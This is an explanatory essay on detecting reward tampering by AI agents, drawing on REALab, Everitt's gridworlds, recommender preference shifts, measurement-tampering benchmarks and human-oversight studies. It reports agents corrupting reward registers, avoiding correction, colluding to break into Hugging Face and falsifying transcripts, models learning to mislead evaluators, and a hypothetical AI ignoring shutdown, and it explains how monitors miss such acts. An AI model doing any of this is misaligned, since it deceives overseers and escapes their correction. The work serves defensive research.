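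In REALab, retraining would have been easy because the experimenters could have labelled each new episode automatically by comparing the true and observed feedback. But anyone who can make this comparison hardly needs the detector, since they could base the penalty on the difference itself, as the researchers did for the supervisor in Seek-Avoid. A designer without access to the true feedback would have to rely on people to find the new tampering, which is slow. An agent that takes 100 million steps in eight hours takes nearly 3,500 a second. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, one person could label about one step in 2,800.

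People would therefore have to choose what to look at. Leike and colleagues suggest detecting inputs unlike the training data and deferring to a human operator when they appear. This might well have caught an agent spinning between two blocks. But an agent improving at the real task also keeps doing things nobody has labelled, so real progress would set off many of the alarms.

Retraining the detector would probably have stopped the agent from using the movement it had found in REALab, and the agent would then have searched for another. With only two blocks to move, it might have run out of options fairly soon, provided that each new detector was also trained on the older examples and still caught the earlier tricks. An assistant that can influence its user through anything it writes has many more options, so a designer couldn't count on the same outcome.

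None of these experiments retrained a detector against an agent that was free to corrupt its own reward. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) did not do so either. It covers measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good, but it does not train a system to avoid tampering. Its researchers say they really care about such training. It would raise questions that detection alone does not, such as how to turn the detector's output into incentives, in what order to train the agent and the detector, and how to steer exploration away from tampering without also discouraging good actions. More recent work on language models does let the detector adapt. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, an auditor learns to recognise exploits while another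 model searches for them.

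## Why is it hard to detect every form of tampering?

A penalty deters an agent from tampering only if the detector catches each method of tampering often enough. A high average detection rate is not sufficient. Retraining the detector on the agent's latest method covers only that method, so to cover them all, a designer has to know where tampering can happen and recognise it when it does.

### Where tampering can happen

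In a 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. Reward-function tampering means changing the implemented reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, in a way its designers did not intend. Input tampering means falsifying the information that the program receives.

They illustrate both with a gridworld, a simple world made of squares, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

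In the version with reward-function tampering, two squares hold the settings of the reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds. A setting flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on its square. The settings start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If it visits the user's square, both settings change to the intended values. An agent that maximises its observed reward instead makes both settings +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

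In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. Similarly, a self-driving car could find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

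An agent can also change the reward function's output without changing the function or its inputs, as the agents in REALab did by moving the register. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats soon became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep.

If the reward function is learned from human feedback, the agent can influence the people who give that feedback. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a kind of reward-function tampering, because the feedback determines what the function becomes. *REALab* gives the example of an assistant that persuades its user not to trust the sources most likely to criticise it.

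An agent can also tamper with the detector. In REALab, the agent can distort both the view of the room and the meter readings that a detector might use. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function cannot penalize the agent once a new one is in place. If the penalty is part of the reward function, the detector therefore has to act before the agent replaces that function.

Different ways of tampering can have the same effect on the learning algorithm but require different checks to detect. Editing a reward function so that it always returns 10 gives the algorithm the same rewards as overwriting the function's output with 10 at every step. A program that inspects the reward function's code will find the edit, but it will miss an overwritten output or a covered camera.

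### What counts as tampering

Even a complete list of the places where tampering can happen would not show which events there count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering in terms of conditions that the designers assume will hold. In the gridworld, the designers assume that the agent won't step on the settings and won't walk around the user to avoid being corrected.

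An agent can break the second condition without touching anything. Everitt and colleagues describe a type of agent that judges future events by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. In the gridworld, this agent avoids the user and the settings and keeps gathering rocks. A detector trained to recognise agents stepping on the settings would flag nothing. It would also have trouble distinguishing this agent from one that missed the user only because the rocks lay in another direction.

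A standard MDP contains states and actions, but it doesn't specify which squares are part of the reward function and which are floor. The designers supply that interpretation. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward-function tampering cannot be determined in a standard MDP.

Detecting input tampering poses a similar problem. A camera's image changes whenever the agent turns its head, which isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the image and the task beyond its intended range. Their definition has to refer to the task because a camera with a photograph placed in front of it still accurately shows the photograph. If the task involves diamonds, the image no longer provides information about them, but a detector can only identify this if it takes the task into account.

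*REALab* has an example that is harder to classify. A personal assistant magnifies its user's screen, which is normally helpful, but this makes parts of the satisfaction survey harder to notice, so the feedback changes. The action is the same whether the assistant did it for the user's eyesight or because training had reinforced whatever made complaints less frequent.

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs. They fall back on measuring the discrepancy between written and read values, so they also count accidents and corruption of feedback that has no bearing on the task. They recommend considering this measure alongside the agent's performance and comparing both with a baseline agent's results.

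That is a sensible way to compare agent designs over thousands of episodes, but a detector that sets a penalty has to judge one step or episode at a time, and it learns to do this from labelled examples. If the labellers count every change to the feedback process as tampering, the assistant loses reward for enlarging the text, but if they count only blatant cases, it can keep whatever it gains from the rest.

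### When the agent changes the user

Tampering is hardest to detect when it changes what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having several possible reward functions, one for each state of mind. The AI system's actions can move the person from one to another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Nearly all the feedback it receives is positive, and Bob gives it sincerely.

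A manipulation detector should flag the first exposure, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same states, transitions and rewards can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, the actions might be piano lessons, which a child hates at first but later wouldn't want to miss. A detector that looks only at how preferences change and how satisfied people are can't distinguish the two cases, because those facts are the same in both.

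Any penalty on influence also needs a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline, and say a system influences the person if it changes the probabilities that possible sequences of preferences would have under that policy. It isn't always clear what doing nothing would be. If a user asks an assistant for advice about a divorce, a refusal may influence her as much as an answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution where it is especially hard.

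The definition identifies influence, whether good or bad, but not which influence a system should avoid. One comparison tested eight ways to settle that by choosing which of a person's preferences count, such as those at the start, at the end, or at each moment. Each of the eight either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

If we judge a system by the preferences a person ends up with, we favour whatever the system has persuaded him to want. Judging by the preferences he starts with can also go wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one. A system that followed his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then to remain one.

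The cautious options, by contrast, rule out too much. One forbids any influence, which makes doing nothing the only optimal policy in most of the examples. Another allows influence only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as inaction, and for Bob this again means doing nothing.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), develops such a penalty for systems that choose what users see in a feed. It uses two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is "natural shifts", meaning how her preferences would have changed if the system had shown her items at random. The ideal baseline would be a person with access to all the content and the ability to take it in, but no data exist on such a person.

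The penalty estimates how much the user would have valued the items she chose if she still had her baseline preferences. A large gap between that estimate and how much she values them now suggests that the system has shifted her preferences toward what it recommends. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet.

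The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Without the penalty, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by their natural preference shifts. With the penalty, engagement fell about 30% to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers had trained the system to raise those two scores, so the result shows that a penalty can steer a recommender towards a baseline, but not that either baseline is the right one.

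These figures come from training and evaluation with access to the users' true dynamics. In practice the detector would be the learned model, and its errors were uneven. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender on behaviour simulated by the model, the model's estimate of the recommender's three scores summed to 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. For a penalised recommender trained the same way, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly overestimated the total for the unpenalised recommender, which had moved users further from their baselines.

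The researchers also chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would lead to manipulation, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways. The penalty is deliberately conservative and applies to any shift away from the two baselines, so a system that introduced someone to chess could lose reward if she developed a lasting love of it.

### What adds new routes

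*REALab* discusses several factors that make tampering more likely, most of which also give the detector more to cover. One is the agent's capability, since a more capable agent finds new ways to tamper more easily and is better at recognising which ones increase its reward. The paper imagines an AI system that manages an economy and earns reward for good figures on unemployment, inflation and output. It discovers ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. Because the system that produces the statistics is so complicated, the economy appears to be doing well.

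The size of the agent's actions also matters. If each action is a small movement, tampering may take a long and precise sequence that random exploration seldom produces. But an agent that gives instructions to other programs can start the whole sequence with one instruction. A detector that monitors only the agent's own actions would record a single command, which might look ordinary.

There are also more ways to tamper when the task involves the same objects or people as the feedback. A robot that stacks boxes has no reason to go near the computer that calculates its reward. But a personal assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, and the better it predicts her reactions, the better it can help or manipulate her. It will come across ways to influence her ratings just by doing its job.

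The agents in REALab showed the effect of this overlap on a small scale. An agent that learned from a simulated supervisor's scores for each action mostly gathered apples, but it picked up a register block when going after an apple had brought it right beside one. In several other experiments, the blocks were so far from the apples that agents never explored enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

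Kumar and colleagues think REALab offers few ways to tamper compared with the real world, even though the agent can push a block without touching it directly. The two-block register can shift the reward, but it cannot raise the reward only for particular actions, as a flattered user might. Agents can solve the tasks without being aware of the registers, and they cannot alter their own code.

For these reasons the paper calls REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", borrowing the programmers' term for a quick check on one piece of software. A method that succeeds in REALab may still fail elsewhere, but people should be extremely wary of using a method in the real world if it fails even there. On this view, the learned detector's failure in REALab is more informative than a success would have been.

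The researchers admit that their judgement is subjective. REALab is stricter than some real settings in that it leaves every feedback component within the agent's reach. Designers of real systems can sometimes prevent this, for instance by keeping a robot physically apart from the machines that compute its reward. A failure in REALab is a warning about systems without that separation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

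In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents given one began looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

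OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them made contact, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer was implemented, rather than to steal the answers. Three investigators reached this judgement about motives after six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to go through and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

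A designer listing ways to tamper with this scorer would probably have started with its code, inputs and output, not another company's computers. The agents also didn't have to change the scorer to benefit from the break-in, since information about how it worked could help them fool it later. A detector that checked only for interference with the scorer could have missed the attack.

The agents also did extensive research into altering the transcripts of their work, a kind of evidence that monitors for language models commonly read. They believed that the scorer would read these transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the data by a shortcut. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

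This evaluation shows that a route to a scorer can begin far outside the scorer. It did not test a tampering penalty, so it provides no evidence about whether one would have deterred the agents.

### Checks that need no list

A detector might catch tampering by checking the result, without needing a list of every possible method. *Countdown-Code*, for example, compared the model's answer with the original arithmetic puzzle. This comparison could catch a wrong answer that had passed, whether the model had rewritten the test or changed the puzzle's target.

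*REALab* describes a similar check for an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the program that calculates its profit. If the firm believes it owns assets worth $1 million and can sell them for only $10, something has corrupted the calculation, and nobody has to know what. (Selling everything regularly would be expensive, so the firm in the example finds out late.)

A detector can also check that the feedback has arrived intact. REALab does this by comparing the value written with the value read, which works however the agent moves the blocks but detects only changes made between writing and reading. If the agent instead tampers with the separate register that reports its score to the feedback provider, the provider calculates a reward from the false score and writes it down, and the agent reads exactly what the provider wrote. The two values match, though the reward is wrong.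 Every step in passing on the information would need its own check, back to the sensors or people it comes from.

Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme solution for input tampering. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it acts in exactly that way. In the gridworld with the taped-over camera, the agent would earn reward for taking one step up, walking to the right and stopping. This rules out every form of input tampering without the designer having to list them. But a designer who knew the correct moves in such detail could program them directly, without reinforcement learning.

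A useful check must leave the agent free to find its own way of doing the task. To check the outcome, designers must define a correct result and measure it without relying on anything the agent could have altered. To check the feedback channel, they need a definite source for the feedback and a trustworthy record of what that source sent. Arithmetic puzzles and many computer games can meet these conditions. But both checks depend on keeping something out of the agent's reach, and Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

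The personal assistant meets neither condition. It is meant to serve the user well, and the main measure of this is her own opinion, which the assistant can influence. The company could give a random group of users a version that does not learn from their ratings, and compare them with the other users after a year. The comparison might show that the assistant had changed what people want on average, but it would not identify which users would have objected to the change beforehand.

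## Can human supervisors always detect tampering if they try hard enough?

A simulation can include an accurate detection meter like the one in *REALab*, but outside a simulation people have to detect the tampering. Kumar and colleagues therefore note that adding the meter would mean assuming that "human supervisors are always capable of detecting tampering, with sufficient effort". They also expected queries to the meter to be limited, which fits this assumption because nobody can give full effort to checking every step an agent takes.

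"Always" is a strong word here. The assumption combines several conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

- The tampering has to leave evidence somewhere. If nobody recorded what a user wanted before her assistant began to influence her, there may be nothing to compare her present wishes with.
- The supervisor has to be able to reach the evidence. It may be on another company's computers, or in a log that the agent can edit.
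- She has to understand it. A record of every line of code an agent ran is of little use to someone who can't tell what the code does.
- She has to be able to afford the check, in money and in time.
- She has to finish while she can still do something about the result.
- Her own judgement has to be intact. A user whom months of flattery have won over may study the evidence carefully and approve of all of it.

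Extra effort helps supervisors most with accessing and understanding evidence of tampering. It can't help when the tampering left no evidence, and it makes checking slower and more expensive.

### Why a designer has to assume something

A designer needs some assumption about where the feedback can be trusted, even though it would be better to do without one. Everitt and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem in 2017 showing that no agent can reliably learn the true reward if corruption can take any form. The observed rewards then have no fixed connection with the true ones, so even the best policy can at most halve the worst possible regret. More experience doesn't help, and a supervisor who saw only the observed rewards would have the same problem.

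Limiting the corruption is not always enough to prevent failure. Everitt's team assumed that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They then considered an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. Even in a world with many good states and no traps, this agent's average regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. In a world of 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

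The agent fails because it learns to seek the observed reward that seems to best indicate a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that same observation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check the reward against an observation made from another state.

Cross-checks can solve this. In a small example from the same paper, there are two states, every reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The agent can observe the rewards of both states from either one. From both, it reads 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These readings must be right, because any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, so it would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It could rule out the pair (1, 0), but the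 true rewards might still be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

Two views were enough here because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent wouldn't have known which one to believe. The general condition is therefore stricter. The agent must be able to observe every state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If at most one state is corrupt (q = 1), three views are enough, because at least two of them will be accurate and agree. When this condition holds and the agent can travel between any two states, the agent that treats rewards as evidence eventually learns enough for its average regret to fall to zero.

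Careful human evaluation is one way to meet the condition. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could evaluate any situation once the agent is back in the lab, where nothing distorts her judgment. This is close to the assumption in *REALab*, but it states explicitly that someone must guarantee either that the lab is safe or that no more than q states are corrupt. The agent cannot verify either from its observations, because a world where every state is corrupt in a consistent way looks the same as one with no corruption.

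The independence of the views also matters. Ten supervisors who read the same falsified report will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little. The theorem suits a faulty sensor, which gives wrong readings in certain places whatever it is measuring. Everitt and colleagues think other assumptions are probably better for analysing a supervisor's own misjudgements.

### What a check costs

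In the trading-firm example from *REALab*, evidence of the tampering exists and anyone can understand it, but getting it is expensive. The firm could expose the AI's changes to the program that calculates profit by selling all its assets for cash, but many of them are hard to sell, so it can't afford to do that often.

To see what the firm could do instead, suppose that it has $100 million in assets and that selling them all and buying them back costs $2 million. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.) A check every month would cost $24 million a year. The firm could instead check in randomly chosen months and penalise the AI whenever the figures turn out to be false. Let a be the probability of a check in any month, G the false profit that the AI can report in a month, and P the penalty. If a check also cancels that month's false profit, the earlier deterrence condition applies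 with a in place of the detection rate, and tampering no longer pays once

a > G / (G + P)

The table shows what this means if the AI can report $1 million of false profit a month.

| Penalty | Monthly chance of a check needed | Average cost of checks per year | Average wait for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $12 million | 2 months |
| $9 million | 10% | $2.4 million | 10 months |
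| $99 million | 1% | $240,000 | 100 months |

In theory, the firm can spend as little as it likes on checks if it raises the penalty enough. Train operators apply the same principle when they inspect few tickets and set the fine much higher than the fare.

Checking less often reduces the expense but lengthens the wait for a check. Suppose that false figures lead the firm into bad trades that lose $2 million a month. Its $100 million then lasts 50 months. With a 1% chance of a check each month, there is a 60% chance that no check takes place before the money runs out. The penalty doesn't make up the loss, because it is only a number subtracted from a reward, unlike a passenger's fine, which goes to the railway.

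None of this would matter if the penalty deterred the AI completely, but the penalised agents in earlier experiments never stopped misbehaving altogether while they were still learning. Suppose that tampering begins with a small probability h in any month despite the penalty, and that it then costs L per month until the next check, about 1/a months later. If a check costs C, the firm pays roughly

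a × C + h × L / a

per month for checks and losses together. This is lowest when a = √(h × L / C). With L and C both equal to $2 million and h equal to 1 in 400, the firm should check about once every 20 months. The penalty doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it saves money on checks only if it also makes tampering less likely to begin.

The agent also learns slowly when checks are rare. If it tampers for 100 months with a 1% chance of a check in each, there is a 37% chance that it never receives a penalty. In that case, it will have learned only that tampering increases its reward.

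Checks must also be accurate, however rare they are. Suppose a check catches tampering with probability d and wrongly reports it in honest work with probability f. Rarer checks need a larger penalty to deter tampering, so an honest AI is falsely accused less often but loses more each time. These effects cancel out, so its average loss is about G × f / d per month, whatever the value of a. Even if checks caught all tampering and were wrong about honest work only 1% of the time, an honest AI would lose about $10,000 a month on average.

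Random checks work worst when the harm is permanent. *REALab* has another example, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system manages a large company. The owners increasingly depend on automated tools to tell them how the company is doing, and for some time the reported results improve. Then the system takes control of the tools and the company's physical assets, and ignores commands to shut down. A check the next day would find overwhelming evidence, but the owners could no longer act on it. When one act does all the damage, shortening the wait for the next check doesn't reduce the loss, so the checks only help if they deter the act or come before it. (In 2020, Kumar and colleagues regarded this as the most worrying of their examples, though one that would need AI very different from the systems of the time.)

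### How much effort can achieve

In less extreme cases, a supervisor has advantages over an automatic detector. She can review a full record afterward instead of keeping up with thousands of steps a second. She can pick a few episodes at random and spend days on each one. To detect tampering, she may need to find only one trace that the agent failed to hide.

There is good evidence that more time makes people more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages. With three minutes per question, the evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time, even before the researchers trained the model further. Groups of three to five people had set the correct answers without a time limit. In a second task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a computer program and typically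 wrote two or three simple tests. The official answer came from an average of 34 tests per problem, which people had designed without a time limit.

People can also recognise cheating in the records that agents leave. NIST, the US standards agency, used a software tool to search the transcripts of AI agents that had taken its benchmark tests, and people then confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. But they were checking cases the tool had already picked out, and NIST says the tool may have missed others. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently labelled reward hacking in synthetic records of coding agents at work. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but all three could still have overlooked the same hack.

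The clearest measurements of accuracy and time come from experiments on ordinary mistakes rather than cheating. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a series of programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

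Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that effort helps, although the longer time includes fixing the code as well as finding the defect. More worryingly, participants didn't know when they needed to try harder. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

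An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. A supervisor who usually sees honest work may therefore put in the least effort when tampering begins.

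Better tools don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), 12 people judged answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web. Half of the answers were wrong. With a plain record of the agent's steps, people judged 72.9% of the answers correctly and took an average of 233 seconds each. With an interface the researchers built, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the record, they judged 77.1% correctly and took an average of 221 seconds.

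The difference amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new interface helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the plain record. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

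These people had minutes, not days, so the experiments show what ordinary supervision achieves but not what "sufficient effort" could achieve. Cheating might also be easier to find than an honest mistake, since an agent rarely has a good reason to edit the test that grades it, but it might be harder to find if training has favoured the kinds of cheating that people overlook.

### Supervisors with AI help

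A supervisor can use AI systems to help her detect tampering. In amplification, she breaks a difficult question into smaller ones and gives them to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and she decides between them. A critique model points out flaws in another model's work, and she judges whether each one is real. The most hopeful version of the sufficient-effort assumption depends on methods like these, because the help could improve along with the agents. She would then only need to follow an argument about tampering that an equally capable assistant had found.

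Some results suggest that a model's critiques can help people find errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small language model answered 46.1% of a set of math exam problems correctly. People who assessed its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed its critiques of those answers were right 56.3% of the time. On an English exam, people took an average of 15 minutes to assess a model's critiques of answers, compared with 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves.

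Debate has also helped people correct their beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. The researchers gave about half of them a mistaken view of the topic beforehand. After reading a short debate between two copies of a strong language model, participants chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but chance could easily explain that difference. A supervisor who asks one model whether another has tampered may therefore gain nothing unless she has reason to trust its answer.

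An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing, although groups of judges did better. When their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models would be much cheaper than human judges, but using them gave mixed results. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered another's from 85.3% to 79.0%.

People also tend to trust the system they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong, but neither of the two kinds of help the researchers tested gave an overall advantage. In one study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed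 an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Automatic auditors can put in much more effort than people, but the returns diminish. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor read each piece of code eight times. Together, the readings flagged 30.0% of the defective code and 16.0% of the correct code. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points to the share of defects found, so more readings would have found more. If the trading firm's checks were this inaccurate, an honest AI would lose about $530,000 a month on average to the penalty, more than half the amount a dishonest one could falsify.

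### When the evidence looks right

In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied mistakes that resulted from training against the people looking for them, which wasn't the case in most of these experiments. They trained two language models, small even then, with rewards that stood in for human approval. For questions about passages, the reward came from a model that imitated human judgements. For programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

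Training barely made the models' answers more correct, but evaluators approved of them more often. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs. For questions about passages, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with the other. The evaluators were choosing between two answers, so 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The trained models started to invent supporting evidence or select it misleadingly. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

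The models had learned to make mistakes that an evaluator with a few minutes was likely to miss, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone and they hadn't interfered with the reward. Evaluators with more time would have caught many of these mistakes, as the untimed answers show. But if a company trained models with slower, more careful evaluators, the same process could favour mistakes that only a still more careful evaluator would notice. The effort needed to catch mistakes may therefore rise as training goes on.

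Human supervisors may be unable to detect some tampering, however hard they try. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its supervisors watch through a camera and reward the system when the diamond appears safe. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might also find a plan with the same effect, since its reward depends on what the camera shows. The supervisors can add more cameras and other sensors, but a system that is good enough at planning could find actions that make all of them look right. The supervisors would then conclude that the diamond was still there, however carefully they studied the readings.

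The system itself may be able to predict that the diamond will be gone, so the supervisors could train it to answer questions about the vault. But two ways of answering would do equally well in training. The system could report its own prediction about the diamond, or it could predict what the supervisors would believe after looking at the sensors and report that. The answers are identical whenever the supervisors can establish the truth for themselves. When the sensor readings mislead them, they will mark the honest answer as wrong. Labelling more examples helps only if some of them are cases where the supervisors know the truth and the sensors alone would have misled them.

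This is a worst-case argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any conceivable situation in which a method would fail, and they don't claim that existing systems behave this way. For now, tampering usually leaves traces that people can follow, such as an edited file or a profit that disappears when someone tries to sell the assets. But even one situation in which every method fails would mean that supervisors can't always detect tampering, however hard they try.

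Cryptographers have reached the related conclusion that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a change in it that no efficient test will find. The supervisor may have full access to the evidence, but finding it would take longer than anyone could wait. In the vault, by contrast, the supervisors might be able to get the missing information by reading the model's internal states instead of relying on its answers.

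## Can a detector use what the model itself knows about tampering?

In the vault example, an AI system that correctly predicts a faked camera image may also have computed that the diamond is gone. That result would be in its activations, the numbers a neural network produces between its input and its output. A detector that read the right activations might identify the tampering even when supervisors looking at the same plan could not.

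In 2023, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published four datasets for testing such detectors in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had asked the general question of how to find out a model's best guess about concrete outcomes. Redwood's researchers narrowed the question to cases where an AI system tampers with several measurements at once. When they announced the paper, their best guess was that this is the most important and tractable part of the problem.

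Asking a language model directly would work on some of the datasets, since GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for one of them. The researchers doubt it would work where a model understands more than people do. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so when asked whether the diamond is there, it may well give the answer a person would believe.

### Trusted and untrusted examples

Each example in the benchmark has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a correct answer. The text usually describes what someone did or plans to do.

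In the trusted set, every measurement matches the correct answer. These examples represent situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, such as the behaviour of an AI system that has so far only imitated human demonstrations. The untrusted set, where measurements may be wrong, represents the system's behaviour after reinforcement learning has made it harder to follow. A detector can learn from the texts and measurements in both sets, but the researchers withhold the correct answers for the untrusted set until they test the detector.

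This arrangement requires less of supervisors than the assumption in *REALab* does. They must be able to rule out tampering in some easy cases, but need not be able to detect it in every case.

The researchers consider untrusted examples in which all the measurements indicate success. They call such an example a real positive if the outcome was good and a fake positive if it was bad. A detector gives each example a score, which should be higher for real positives. The benchmark measures performance by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score fake positives higher than real ones.

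### A diamond in a vault

The first dataset consists of short Python programs based on the vault story. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and then a robber act on it, and the program takes three measurements. It checks whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the contents.

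In one fake positive, the protector changes the code that reports shine so that it always returns a diamond's value, and the code that prints the contents so that it always lists a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are positive, although the diamond is gone. If the protector had changed only the printing code, the rock would have failed the shine test, and the measurements would have disagreed.

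This behaviour is reward tampering if the designers meant to give a point for a diamond in the vault, because someone has falsified the inputs to the reward function. If their written rule gives a point for the appearance of a diamond, the behaviour is gaming.

The researchers wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 for hard ones. Trusted programs use only the easy actions. The dataset has eight versions, each leaving out a different quarter of the hard actions. Each version has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives and 15% have measurements that disagree.

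### Stories, rewritten texts and functions

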